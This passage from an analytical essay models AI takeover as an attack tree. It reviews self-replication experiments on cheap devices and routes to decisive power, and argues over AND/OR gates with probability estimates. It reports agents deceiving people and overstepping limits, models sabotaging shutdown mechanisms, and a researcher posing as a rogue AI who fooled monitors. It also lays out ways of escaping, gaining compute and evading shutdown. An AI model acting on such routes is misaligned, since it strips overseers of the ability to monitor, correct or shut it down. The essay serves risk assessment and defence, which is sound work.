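Another experiment shows how the probability of success falls with each step in such a chain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an agent that found vulnerabilities about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then replicated 88% of the time. Each rate is conditional on the step before it, so multiplying them gives 37% for the full attack. The agent had ready-made tools for replication, so 88% is probably too high for an agent without them.

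### What Anthropic's replication study found

In October 2026, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman studied whether an AI could replicate without data centres, on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported that small models might be months away from being able to do this. News coverage tended to merge three separate experiments, which had quite different results.

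One experiment tested whether a small model can get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of the 9 types tested. Nolan reports that when small models could leave notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Another tested whether cheap devices can run a useful model. No single television box had enough memory, so the researchers, not the AI, split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 boxes that cost about $55 each. It worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one), so a short paragraph would take several minutes.

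The replication experiment used eight cloud computers set up to imitate Android devices, on a network isolated from the internet. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, lists four steps in a full cycle: finding a target, gaining the ability to run programs on it, setting up the model there, and spreading onward. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

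Two conditions made this easier than it would be in reality. The imitation devices required no login, so gaining access took almost no skill, and Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server, and the model it installed on them had only 8 billion parameters. This means GLM-5.2 spread a different, weaker model rather than copying itself.

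Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (Dispute Index, 2026) records this and similar objections from others. Kurtzer is right about what the experiment left out, but the researchers had stated most of it themselves. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Palisade's agents did have to find their own way in, so the objection about access does not apply to all the evidence.

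The forecast is weaker than the experiments. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate, but they call this a rough estimate. Saxton's trial gives a sense of where the smallest models start. A model with 1 billion parameters, running on a cheap home computer, was given a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

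Spreading to household devices would help a rogue AI evade shutdown more than it would help it gain compute. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, contained more than two million at its peak, many of them television boxes. Researchers estimate that an AI that took over all of them would have the equivalent of about 40 H100s, the data-centre chips on which many AI companies run their models. That is a small fraction of one data centre, enough to run many copies of a small model but no help in running a large one. To get more, a rogue AI would have to compete for chips with every business that wants them.

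Older reviews of this evidence are more cautious. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies on how well they measured eight properties relevant to loss of control. It rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it included on the subject had conflicting results. But its evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025, before most of the progress that Palisade measured.

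An AI can skip this whole stage by staying on the computers where it already runs. A rogue deployment inside the developer's data centre uses the developer's chips and electricity, so it needs neither money nor an identity, and it can run a full-size model. A model that governments and companies have put to work also has its compute provided, openly and already paid for. Any AI needs some compute, but a plan needs a step for acquiring it only if the AI moves elsewhere.

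### Evading shutdown

This stage has the most direct evidence in the defenders' favour of the four. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that "not highly robust" in the four-company assessment meant the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

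The reason is that the agents' abilities were uneven. They completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills a hidden deployment needs most. METR also found that agents often deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

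The companies' monitoring was weaker than these findings might suggest. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Advanced models still do their hardest thinking in written language, which monitors can read, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring as the researcher did. The defence depends heavily on AI systems continuing to reason in language people can follow.

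The threat matrix likewise records that models have detected and sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in controlled experiments, but nobody has tested them against layered defences with people actively responding. Agents had almost no success at remotely controlling a network of hijacked machines. The matrix also records scores near zero for recursive replication, in which each copy gathers resources and produces further copies. Those scores come from RepliBench, and Palisade's run through four countries suggests they are out of date, at least for the copying.

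METR's findings may also date quickly, because it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its publications on the subject since then cover only one company, Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on much more access but concerned a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Neither review addresses whether the agents of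 late 2026 could survive a determined shutdown.

A plan could avoid the task in three ways. The AI could stay unnoticed, so nobody tries to switch it off. It could finish before people react. Or people could notice in time and still fail to act. *Takeover Not Required* discusses this third possibility. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, but it gives its author's view rather than the institute's.

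Servers and power grids have switches, but someone has to decide to use them, and the essay argues that there is no authority that all political parties and rival countries would listen to. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. A shutdown in response to an AI would last far longer, and many people would deny that the threat was real. The essay adds that a hospital that saves twice as many patients with AI cannot stop using it without letting some of them die, so each generation of AI is harder to switch off than the one before.

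All this applies fully to an AI on which whole economies depend, but much less to a rogue deployment at one company, which the company has the authority and every reason to shut down. The coordination problem grows with the number of parties who have to agree, so it is worst for an AI that is already everywhere, whether it spread or people installed it. The US Congress has begun to consider who should have the authority to shut down an AI. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", as DW reported.

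Shutdown also has to reach every copy. Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to switch off, although it would spread slowly, taking days to double. If a model has planted a backdoor for a successor, people can shut down the original without stopping the plan. Every plan needs something with the AI's goals to still be running when it matters.

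### Power, chips and repairs

Upkeep takes a lot of physical work. Power stations need fuel and spare parts, chips fail, and the factories that make new ones rely on suppliers in many countries.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), from the US policy institute RAND Corporation, lists four things an AI would need in order to cause human extinction. It would need extinction as an objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help and do not notice, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. These requirements form another AND gate, and the last one corresponds to upkeep in the example tree.

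Takeover is a weaker goal than extinction, however, and the difference matters most at this stage. Machines would have to do all the maintenance if everyone were dead, but living people could do it for pay, under threat or because they do not realise who is in charge. Human rulers have held power for centuries without knowing how to repair a mill. An AI in control of wages, food or weapons could keep the existing workers running the power stations, so it would not need to wait for robots that could replace them.

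*Takeover Not Required* challenges this stage by claiming that humans will willingly and enthusiastically put AI in charge of the economy and its infrastructure long before any conflict. It argues that competition will push them to do so. If two investment firms have equally good AI systems, but one has a team check every recommendation while the other simply follows the advice, the second will make many more trades and far more money once the AI reliably beats human traders. The same pressure applies wherever checking is slow. In 2016, Google was already using AI to cut the energy it used to cool its servers by 40%. The essay concludes that, because buyers prefer the most capable system, the system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably already run a good part of humanity's infrastructure.

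The argument is persuasive about access, since companies have given AI agents access to code, databases and payment systems with less supervision than early safety researchers expected. It is weaker as a claim about every system that matters. A firm that skips checks outcompetes its rivals only while the AI's mistakes cost less than the checking, and in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, regulators require checks regardless of their effect on profits. An AI that runs a system may also still need the people in it. For example, an AI that schedules a power station's output depends on someone to replace the turbine blades. The essay allows for this by saying that an AI could use what it controls to build its own power supply and supply chains, but it does not discuss how long this would take or how visible it would be.

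Evidence on AI systems is thinnest here. RepliBench, the threat matrix and Anthropic's experiments all concern software, and none measures how close AI is to maintaining a power grid or a chip factory. The review by Uuk and colleagues also leaves out the handover, since it covers only systems that actively resist control and excludes cases in which people delegate important decisions until they can no longer oversee them.

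The AI also does not need to be able to maintain everything at the start, because most machines that work on the day of the takeover will still work a week later, and many will work a year later. It needs that ability only by the time existing stocks run down and human cooperation ends. Until then, people who refuse to cooperate still have some leverage, provided they know what is happening and can act together.

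### Which AND gates survive

Each stage describes an outcome that every takeover needs, though not a task that every plan must include. A takeover by definition requires that something with the AI's goals is running on hardware that somebody maintains, and that the people who object to it can't correct it. The harder tasks, such as stealing weights, earning money, defeating a search and replacing human workers, are necessary only under particular assumptions.

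The AI must steal the weights if they are private and it cannot achieve its aims from inside the developer's systems. It must acquire compute if it leaves those systems. It must defeat a shutdown if people notice it in time and can agree to act. It must use machines to maintain the infrastructure if humans will be dead, or will refuse and cannot be forced.

These assumptions are linked, so an AI that avoids one task often makes another harder. For example, an AI that stays in its developer's data centre avoids the compute step. Removing that step's 0.6 from the calculation raises the total from 3.9% to 6.6%. But the developer owns the machines and can inspect or unplug them, so the chance of evading shutdown ought to be lower than 0.4. If it is 0.2, the total is 3.3%, which is worse than the 3.9% for leaving. Staying is better only if the chance of evading shutdown there is above 0.24 (0.4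 × 0.6). METR's findings from early 2026 suggest that this chance was very low for a large deployment.

The handover that *Takeover Not Required* describes is more dangerous because it removes several tasks without this penalty. If people have already given the AI freedom of action and compute, and will keep the infrastructure running for it, the AI only has to evade shutdown and gain decisive power.

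| Version of the example tree | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|
| All five stages necessary | 3.9% |
| AI stays in the data centre, chance of evading shutdown still 0.4 | 6.6% |
| AI stays in the data centre, chance of evading shutdown 0.2 | 3.3% |
| People hand over everything except decisive power, but can still shut the AI down | 26% |
| As above, and people cannot agree on a shutdown | 66% |

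The AND at the top therefore gives the most protection against an AI that has to work in secret, early on, at a company that is watching for it. Each of the four stages is then a real obstacle, and by METR's account the agents of early 2026 could not have got past the third. The AND gives the least protection against an AI that people trust and depend on, as in the last row of the table, where only the OR gate over the three routes to decisive power is left.

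## The alternative routes to decisive power

Several authors have named the routes to decisive power that the example tree labels only A, B and C. Their models differ in what is at the top and where the OR gates go, and both choices affect how many separate chances an AI appears to have.

### A fault tree of superintelligence catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree whose top event is a global catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by a superintelligence. An AND gate joins the two events below it: the superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Each of these has three conditions of its own, so the catastrophe requires all six:

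- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Humans build a "seed AI", one that can begin to improve itself.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they do not commit to this view. A takeover by an AI that then treated people well would therefore not count as the catastrophe at the top of their tree. The event closest to AI takeover is one level down, where the superintelligence gains its advantage, and only the first three conditions belong to it.

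The OR gates come lower still, and many of them concern how the AI comes about. The seed AI may have a new design or emulate a human brain. Its self-improvement may be fast or slow, and either kind may come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. The tree has no equivalent of Routes A, B and C. In it, the superintelligence has a decisive advantage once containment fails, which is equivalent to setting the OR gate in the example tree to 1.

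This follows from defining containment very broadly, as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining such an advantage. But the model includes only restrictions on the AI, enforcement by other AIs, and the enhancement of human abilities. Barrett and Baum leave out whatever else the rest of society might do, so the tree doesn't include an army fighting back.

They also describe one gate inconsistently. They first write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, which is an OR gate. They then restate this as the AI gaining its advantage if it becomes superintelligent and nobody contains it, which is an AND gate. If the two safeguards are independent and each has a 0.5 chance of failing, containment fails with probability 0.75 under the OR gate and 0.25 under the AND gate. The AND gate fits their definition better,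 because a contained superintelligence has not gained a decisive advantage.

Barrett and Baum deliberately leave two other gates undecided. One covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as stable goals and openness to correction. If any one measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, so the gate is an AND. If developers need all four, a single failure is enough, so the gate is an OR. They label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest assigning a probability to each possibility. If each measure has a 0.5 chance of failing, the AND gives 0.06 and the OR gives 0.94. An analyst who thinks the two gates equally likely gets 0.5, and learning which gate is correct would move that figure further than any new evidence about a single measure.

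The tree itself contains no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum considered many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

### Scenarios from a menu

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, puts more weight on alternative routes. Most discussion at the time followed a single story, in which researchers build an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Critics could fairly object that this story depends on many details, so Sotala looked for scenarios of the form "A or B or C", where any one path could end badly.

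The result is a menu with five headings: how great the AI's advantage is, how capable the AI must be before it stops cooperating, where its capability comes from, how it gains autonomy, and whether there is one AI or several. A scenario combines one entry from each heading. Drawn as an attack tree, the menu would be roughly an AND gate over several ORs. Excluding the capability threshold, which is a sliding scale, it has 22 entries and yields 324 combinations. Many of these differ only in a detail and some make little sense, so the number is a poor measure of how exposed humanity is.

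Sotala also drops the requirement that the AI be superintelligent. The AI needs only "crucial capabilities", such as social manipulation or cyberwarfare, that are strong enough to overcome the world's defences at the time. It does not need to escape either, because a company might release it to keep up with competitors, or keep it formally confined as an adviser whose advice nobody dares to reject.

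Sotala's top event is broader than takeover because it includes a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. In one of his four example scenarios, many weak AIs turn on humanity despite poor odds, because each thinks its odds will get worse if it waits and a stronger rival appears. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An analyst who copies the list of routes into a takeover tree has to leave that scenario out, because nobody ends up in lasting control. The list also has no probabilities.

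### What a graph can show

In the short post *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, Morgan S (2026) replaces the tree with an attack graph, a computer security diagram that shows which of an attacker's subgoals make others possible. The graph starts from a small rogue deployment and ends with some sort of weapon that gives the AI a decisive strategic advantage. The subgoals in between include a larger rogue deployment inside the company, money, more compute, unpublished scientific information and hidden access to infrastructure. Morgan S doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

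An analyst who draws a graph can start from the attacker's position instead of the goal and work out what the attacker can reach. Each step appears once, with an arrow for each use, so money that pays for both compute and human helpers is one point with two arrows. In a strict tree, the analyst has to draw money twice and may then count it twice, like the forged badge in the office example. A graph can also contain loops, as when compute earns money that buys more compute.

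An AI's starting position matters because, as Morgan S points out, its cognitive capabilities are different from its physical affordances, meaning the equipment it can already use. An AI in charge of a large robot army would have to do little more than disable its off switch, while an equally capable AI in a guarded data centre would have to do much more. An analyst can show these two AIs as different starting points on one graph, but would have to prune a tree separately for each.

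However, arrows alone do not show whether a gate is AND or OR. If money and compute both lead to another step, a reader cannot tell whether the AI needs both or only one unless the diagram marks it. Shostack's indented list had the same fault. A graph with loops is more realistic but also harder to put numbers on, because it has no leaves from which to start the bottom-up calculation.

### The routes that authors name

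The fastest route is technological, with an AI improving itself or its successors until nobody can compete. Barrett and Baum's whole tree assumes this kind of growth, and Morgan S treats it as a shortcut that would make most of the stepping stones unnecessary. It is also the main short-term worry of Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes at length an interview in which Christiano describes AI companies increasingly automating their own research, which could then speed up sharply.

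An AI could also gain power through automated military or industrial systems, either by taking control of machines that people have built or by building its own.

A third route is political influence, which the AI gains by persuading, paying or threatening people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that secretly rules a country through human puppets. The AI would need different methods in different countries, such as a secret adviser in North Korea and a puppet politician in the United States. This makes it difficult to take many countries at once, and the delay gives other AIs time to take over elsewhere. Political control of one country may therefore be only a step towards decisive power.

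In a gradual handover, people give up control willingly. In Sotala's version, companies, governments and individuals hand over functions to AIs until the AIs make all the decisions. People know this is risky but continue because the systems are profitable and by then too much depends on them. MIRI's essay *Takeover Not Required* recommends judging such stories by starting from the present world and "playing the video forward", since one can almost always construct a plausible story in which things go well. The same test should apply to every route here, because it is not much harder to construct a plausible story in which things go badly.

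### The dispute over the military route

In late 2026 the military route was the most disputed. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes a typical version by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. In her scenario, AI agents take on more and more of an AI company's work, until a rogue group of them controls both the company and the development of future AI. By then governments and militaries may depend entirely on these systems, so the AIs could seize "hard power". Steckler cites the online post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* as a summary of such accounts. In the most common version, a military builds drones and other weapons and hands control of them to the AI, which then turns them against that military.

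This version is attractive because the AI does not have to defeat an army from outside. People do most of the work by automating the weapons, which leaves the AI only the task in Morgan S's example of the robot army.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a faster sequence that Christiano described in November 2026. In this sequence, a rogue swarm of agents gains control of its own company and copies itself outside it. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. The whole sequence could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months.

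Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano puts the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence built within the year would have a better than 30% chance of taking over before the year ended. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano considers takeover over three years at full speed "something like a coin flip".

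None of these figures covers only the military route. Christiano's definition of takeover requires that AI systems "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. It does not mention robots or battles. His reasons for expecting resistance to fail are partly political. In one of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government took dramatic action to shut the AI down, an ordinary person might not know whether the problem was the AI, the government abusing AI or the companies abusing it.

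Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, published the sceptical article on 30 October, shortly before Christiano's lectures. The argument has the shape of an attack tree. An AI would have to want to seize power by force, be physically able to defeat or deter militaries, and face humans careless enough to let it. It could then proceed in any of three ways, or some combination of them:

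- It takes control of existing weapons, or makes the armed forces unable to use them.
- It builds its own arsenal, in automated factories or with human workers.
- It gets militaries not to fight, by persuading or threatening their leaders or by controlling something so dangerous that resistance looks too risky.

Steckler argues against the route of taking control of existing weapons, citing the size of the military and the age of its equipment. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its equipment is physically guarded, needs human operators and has no internet connection. Steckler alone was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The AI-equipped drones now in service are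 mostly flown by pilots and have to be launched by crews.

Replacing all this with weapons an AI could run would take a long time. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that "compounding unlikelihood" makes the worst scenarios improbable. This is an AND-gate argument, though Steckler gives no numbers.

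Christiano and Steckler disagree most clearly about the internet. In Christiano's sequence, control of internet infrastructure comes just before the government falls, whereas Steckler says it would leave the army's equipment working. Steckler seems right about the helicopters and rifles, but an army also needs orders, fuel and a shared idea of who the enemy is, and the confusion Christiano describes would affect everyone who provides these. Steckler includes this possibility among the three approaches, and the fact that the equipment would still work does little to rule it out.

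Christiano and Steckler disagree less about time than it first appears, because Christiano's estimate of months is for the growth of AI's abilities, while Steckler's estimate of decades is for re-equipping armies. Both could be right, in which case most weapons would still need human crews if a superintelligence were built in 2027. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, takes a middle position. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he agreed that current drones are largely remote-controlled but thought that competition might force militaries to hand control to machines, because war would become too fast for human thought. He expected this to take decades.

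An AI that arrived before the robots would have to wait for them or use another route. Waiting is risky because, as Steckler notes, the world would grow more alert to the danger in the meantime. A rival AI might also act first, as Sotala points out. Even if procurement is slow in one country, an AI might find its opening in whichever major military automates fastest. But controlling one military would not give the AI decisive power unless that military could defeat or deter the rest.

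Steckler makes a strong case that an AI could not seize today's arsenals by hacking them. This is compatible with much of what Christiano fears, since closing one of several routes, like Route A in the example tree, leaves most of the danger in place. To lower Christiano's 10% to 1%, a sceptic would have to show either that the other routes are nearly closed too, or that they all depend on the military one.

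### How separate the routes are

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* suggests that classic arguments about AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over "very easily, via a wide variety of paths". Whether a long list of routes supports that assumption depends on how many of them could still succeed when the others fail.

Sotala lists eight sources of capability, not counting "something else". Steckler's three military approaches would bring the total to eleven, but one of them, getting militaries to stand down, is largely a case of Sotala's social manipulation, so the combined list has ten.

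The ten routes reduce to three: the AI gets far ahead in technology, it gets people to act for it, or people hand it control. Four are ways to get ahead, through spare hardware, faster thinking, an intelligence explosion, or growth by many AIs together. Three more (biological warfare, cyberwarfare and building an arsenal) are mainly ways to use superior technology. Social manipulation is the political route, which works through people. The last two, a gradual shift of power to AIs and the seizure of existing weapons, both depend on people having handed control to machines.

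Sotala introduced crucial capabilities because an AI might be dangerous at one thing without being ahead in everything, so one could object that this reduction merges too much. But a weapon that does enormous damage does not by itself provide lasting control. In Morgan S's account, an AI without vastly superior science also needs people or programmable machinery to do its physical work, so it relies on persuasion, hacking or access that somebody has given it. The reduction could also go further. An adviser whose recommendations nobody rejects exercises political influence and receives a handover at the same time. If the two always go together, only two distinct routes remain.

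On this grouping, the military route is the last stage of several other routes. An AI can take over weapons only after people have automated them, build weapons only with factories or workers, and make armies stand down only by influencing people. Many vivid endings are also last stages of other routes. *Stuxnet not Skynet*, named after the computer worm that fed false information to Iranian nuclear technicians, describes a scenario in which an AI already runs everything while people see faked images on their screens, then lists several ways the AI could kill them. Humanity has already lost by that point, so adding more endings doesn't make takeover more likely.

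Even the three broad routes share steps:

| Route | Secrecy | Compute | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological superiority | until nobody can catch up | a great deal | to build what the AI designs |
| Political influence | about who is behind events | some | throughout |
| Gradual handover | only about the AI's aims | people supply it | people supply it |

The example tree rightly treats compute as a separate stage, since every route needs it. Secrecy is harder to separate out because it matters at different times. Morgan S thinks an AI could gather money, information and compute with little risk of detection, but recruiting people for physical work carries a risk that is hard to quantify. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI that controls a country is most vulnerable to outside strikes while it builds the robots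 it needs. In both accounts, the danger to the AI rises when its plan moves from computers into the physical world. A defender who watches for that transition covers several routes without knowing which one the AI has chosen.

Several routes may also depend on the same AI supplier. If one company's models advise ministers, run factories and guide weapons, an AI that controls the company has three routes open at once. In its work on coups led by humans, Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. With the same measure in place, an AI that controlled one provider would not automatically control the others.

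The example tree shows how much a shared step can matter. Suppose each of the three routes needs the same human helpers, whom the AI recruits with probability 0.5, and then works with probability 0.6. Each route still has a 0.3 chance. But if recruitment fails, all three fail, so the chance that at least one works is

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.468

instead of 0.657, and the probability of takeover falls from 3.9% to 2.8%.

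The gap between independent routes and routes that share a step widens as the list grows. Ten independent routes with a 0.3 chance each would give the AI a 0.97 chance of decisive power. If all ten depended on the same recruitment, with a 0.5 chance for recruitment and 0.6 for the rest of each route, the AI's chance would be about 0.5, roughly the same as with two independent routes. If recruitment had a 0.6 chance and the rest of each route 0.5, the AI's chance would be about 0.6, between the values for two and three independent routes.

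The assumption that one recruitment serves every route is an exaggeration. The people who would build machinery for pay may not be the ones who could order an army to stand down, and an AI that failed to recruit one group might succeed with the other. Real routes therefore fall somewhere between being fully independent and all depending on the same recruitment.

A route that avoids the shared recruitment step adds far more to the AI's chance of decisive power than another route that needs it. If recruitment has a 0.5 chance of success, going from two routes that depend on it to ten raises the chance of decisive power only from 0.42 to 0.5. Adding one route with a 0.3 chance that did not depend on recruitment would then raise it to 0.65. Gradual handover is the most plausible candidate, because people would help openly without thinking of themselves as recruits.

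## Where the weakest-link argument assumes an OR at the top

In the example tree, even an AI that was certain to gain decisive power would take over with a probability of only 6%. The weakest-link argument reaches a much gloomier answer by making one undefended route enough for the whole takeover. It has three premises:

1. An AI can take over if at least one route is undefended.
2. There are so many routes that defenders will leave at least one undefended.
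3. A superintelligence will find and use any route that defenders have left undefended.

It follows that a superintelligence will take over, and that defending only some of the routes achieves little.

### Two meanings of "route"

"Route" can mean a complete plan, with every step included, or a single open step, such as an unpatched server or an official who takes bribes.

If "route" means a complete plan, premise 1 is true by definition, since a plan with nothing in its way succeeds. But premise 2 then means that defenders will leave every step of some plan open, which is a strong claim. If "route" means one open step, premise 2 is almost certainly true, because there will always be an unpatched server somewhere. But premise 1 becomes doubtful, because an unpatched server gives the AI control of the world only if nothing else stands in the way. In a tree where no step appears twice, that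 requires every gate above the step, including the one at the top, to be an OR.

The argument is persuasive when a reader accepts premise 1 in the first sense and premise 2 in the second, but it relies on the unstated premise that one open step amounts to a complete plan.

The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* comes close to stating this premise. It attributes the historical success of attackers to a "many-to-one" problem, in which the defence has to secure many vulnerabilities and the offence needs only one. It then proposes a "single domain theorem", under which the offence breaks the whole defence if it can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. The theorem is true, but only because the phrase "sufficient for takeover" assumes the OR gate. The dispute is over whether victory in hacking or biology alone would be sufficient.

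Even the essay's hypothetical example of a short takeover is a chain of steps. The AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again. Defenders could stop the plan by interrupting any one of these steps. The essay also recommends a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's holes. That advice makes sense only if the attacker has to get through more than one layer.

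### Any tree can have an OR at the top

A defender of the weakest-link argument could redraw the tree with an OR at the top, but that alone wouldn't show how hard the goal is to reach. On Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, an analyst can rewrite any attack tree as an equivalent list of complete plans joined by an OR gate, so that one open plan is enough. This includes the tree for a vault with twenty locks that the thief must open one after another.

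An analyst can also go the other way and put an AND at the top of any tree. Take a simplified version of Schneier's safe, which a thief can open only by picking the lock or by eavesdropping. These two descriptions are equivalent:

- pick the lock OR (listen AND the owner says the combination)
- (pick the lock OR listen) AND (pick the lock OR the owner says the combination)

Picking the lock appears in both halves of the second version, so it is still enough on its own. The list of minimal attacks stays the same however the analyst draws the tree. A minimal attack is a set of steps that achieves the goal and in which every step is necessary. The safe has one minimal attack with a single step, picking the lock, and another with two steps. Every minimal attack in the example takeover tree has five steps, so no single open step is enough.

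### 243 plans

A long list of plans can make a defender's position look worse than it is. Suppose that each of the five stages in the example tree, not only decisive power, could be achieved in three ways. A complete plan uses one way for each stage, so there are 3⁵ = 243 plans, which would seem like far too many for a defender to deal with one at a time.

But the AI builds all 243 plans from the same 15 ways. Every plan includes one of the three ways of evading shutdown, so a defender who blocks those three stops all 243. By contrast, blocking ten ways, two at each stage, would leave one complete plan open.

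Now suppose that each way is open with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that a particular plan is open at all five stages is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. An analyst who treated the 243 plans as independent would calculate

1 − (1 − 0.3⁵)²⁴³ = 0.45

The correct calculation first finds the chance that a stage has at least one open way, which is 0.657, and then multiplies across the five stages:

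(1 − 0.7³)⁵ = 0.657⁵ = 0.12

| What has to be open | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 ways | 99.5% |
| At least one of the 243 plans, wrongly treated as independent | 45% |
| At least one of the 243 plans, allowing for the ways they share | 12% |

The 45% is too high because plans that share steps tend to be open together. The average number of open plans is about 0.6 in both calculations, but when plans overlap, an AI with any open plan has nearly five on average, so it has none much more often. Seven times out of eight, finding something undefended does not get the AI to the top of the tree, even though it is almost certain to find something. That near-certainty, shown in the first row of the table, makes the weakest-link argument seem inevitable.

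### The repaired argument

The argument becomes valid if premise 1 is changed to "an AI can take over when every stage has at least one open way." Premise 2 must then be that defenders will leave at least one way open at every stage, which is harder to show but could well be true. If each of the five stages had eleven ways instead of three, and each way were still open with probability 0.3, the AI would have an open way through all five stages about 90% of the time.

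The list of ways has to be long at every stage, though. If four of the stages had eleven ways and evading shutdown had only one, the probability would fall from 90% to 28%. Anyone who accepts the repaired argument therefore has to show that no stage has so few ways that people can guard them well. Pointing out that there are many ways to gain power does not show this, because those ways may all belong to the same stage.

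The essay *Option control* describes the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from having a decisive strategic advantage. If it is true, people without such help could not block even one stage of a superintelligent AI's plan. But this is a substantial claim about the limits of human defences, and listing more attacks does not help establish it. It also applies only to a superintelligent AI, so it leaves open what people could do about a weaker system that was still trying to escape or find compute.

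### Weakest link and best shot

Economists have studied both situations from the defenders' side. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) examines public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Under the weakest-link rule, the level of protection equals the smallest contribution. The usual example is a ring of dykes around an island, where the sea comes in at the lowest one. Under the best-shot rule, protection equals the largest contribution. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the example of a city with several walls, where only the highest one matters.

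An OR gate in an attack tree puts defenders in the weakest-link situation, and an AND gate puts them in the best-shot situation.

The best-shot rule gives defenders more reason to leave the work to others, so they may not do better under it than under the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer found that people provide too little of a public good under both rules, and that the shortfall is worse under best shot. A landowner who neglects one section of the dyke floods everybody, including himself, but if only the highest wall counts, each builder can hope that someone else will build it. In Varian's model, the party that gains most relative to its costs does all the work and the others contribute nothing.

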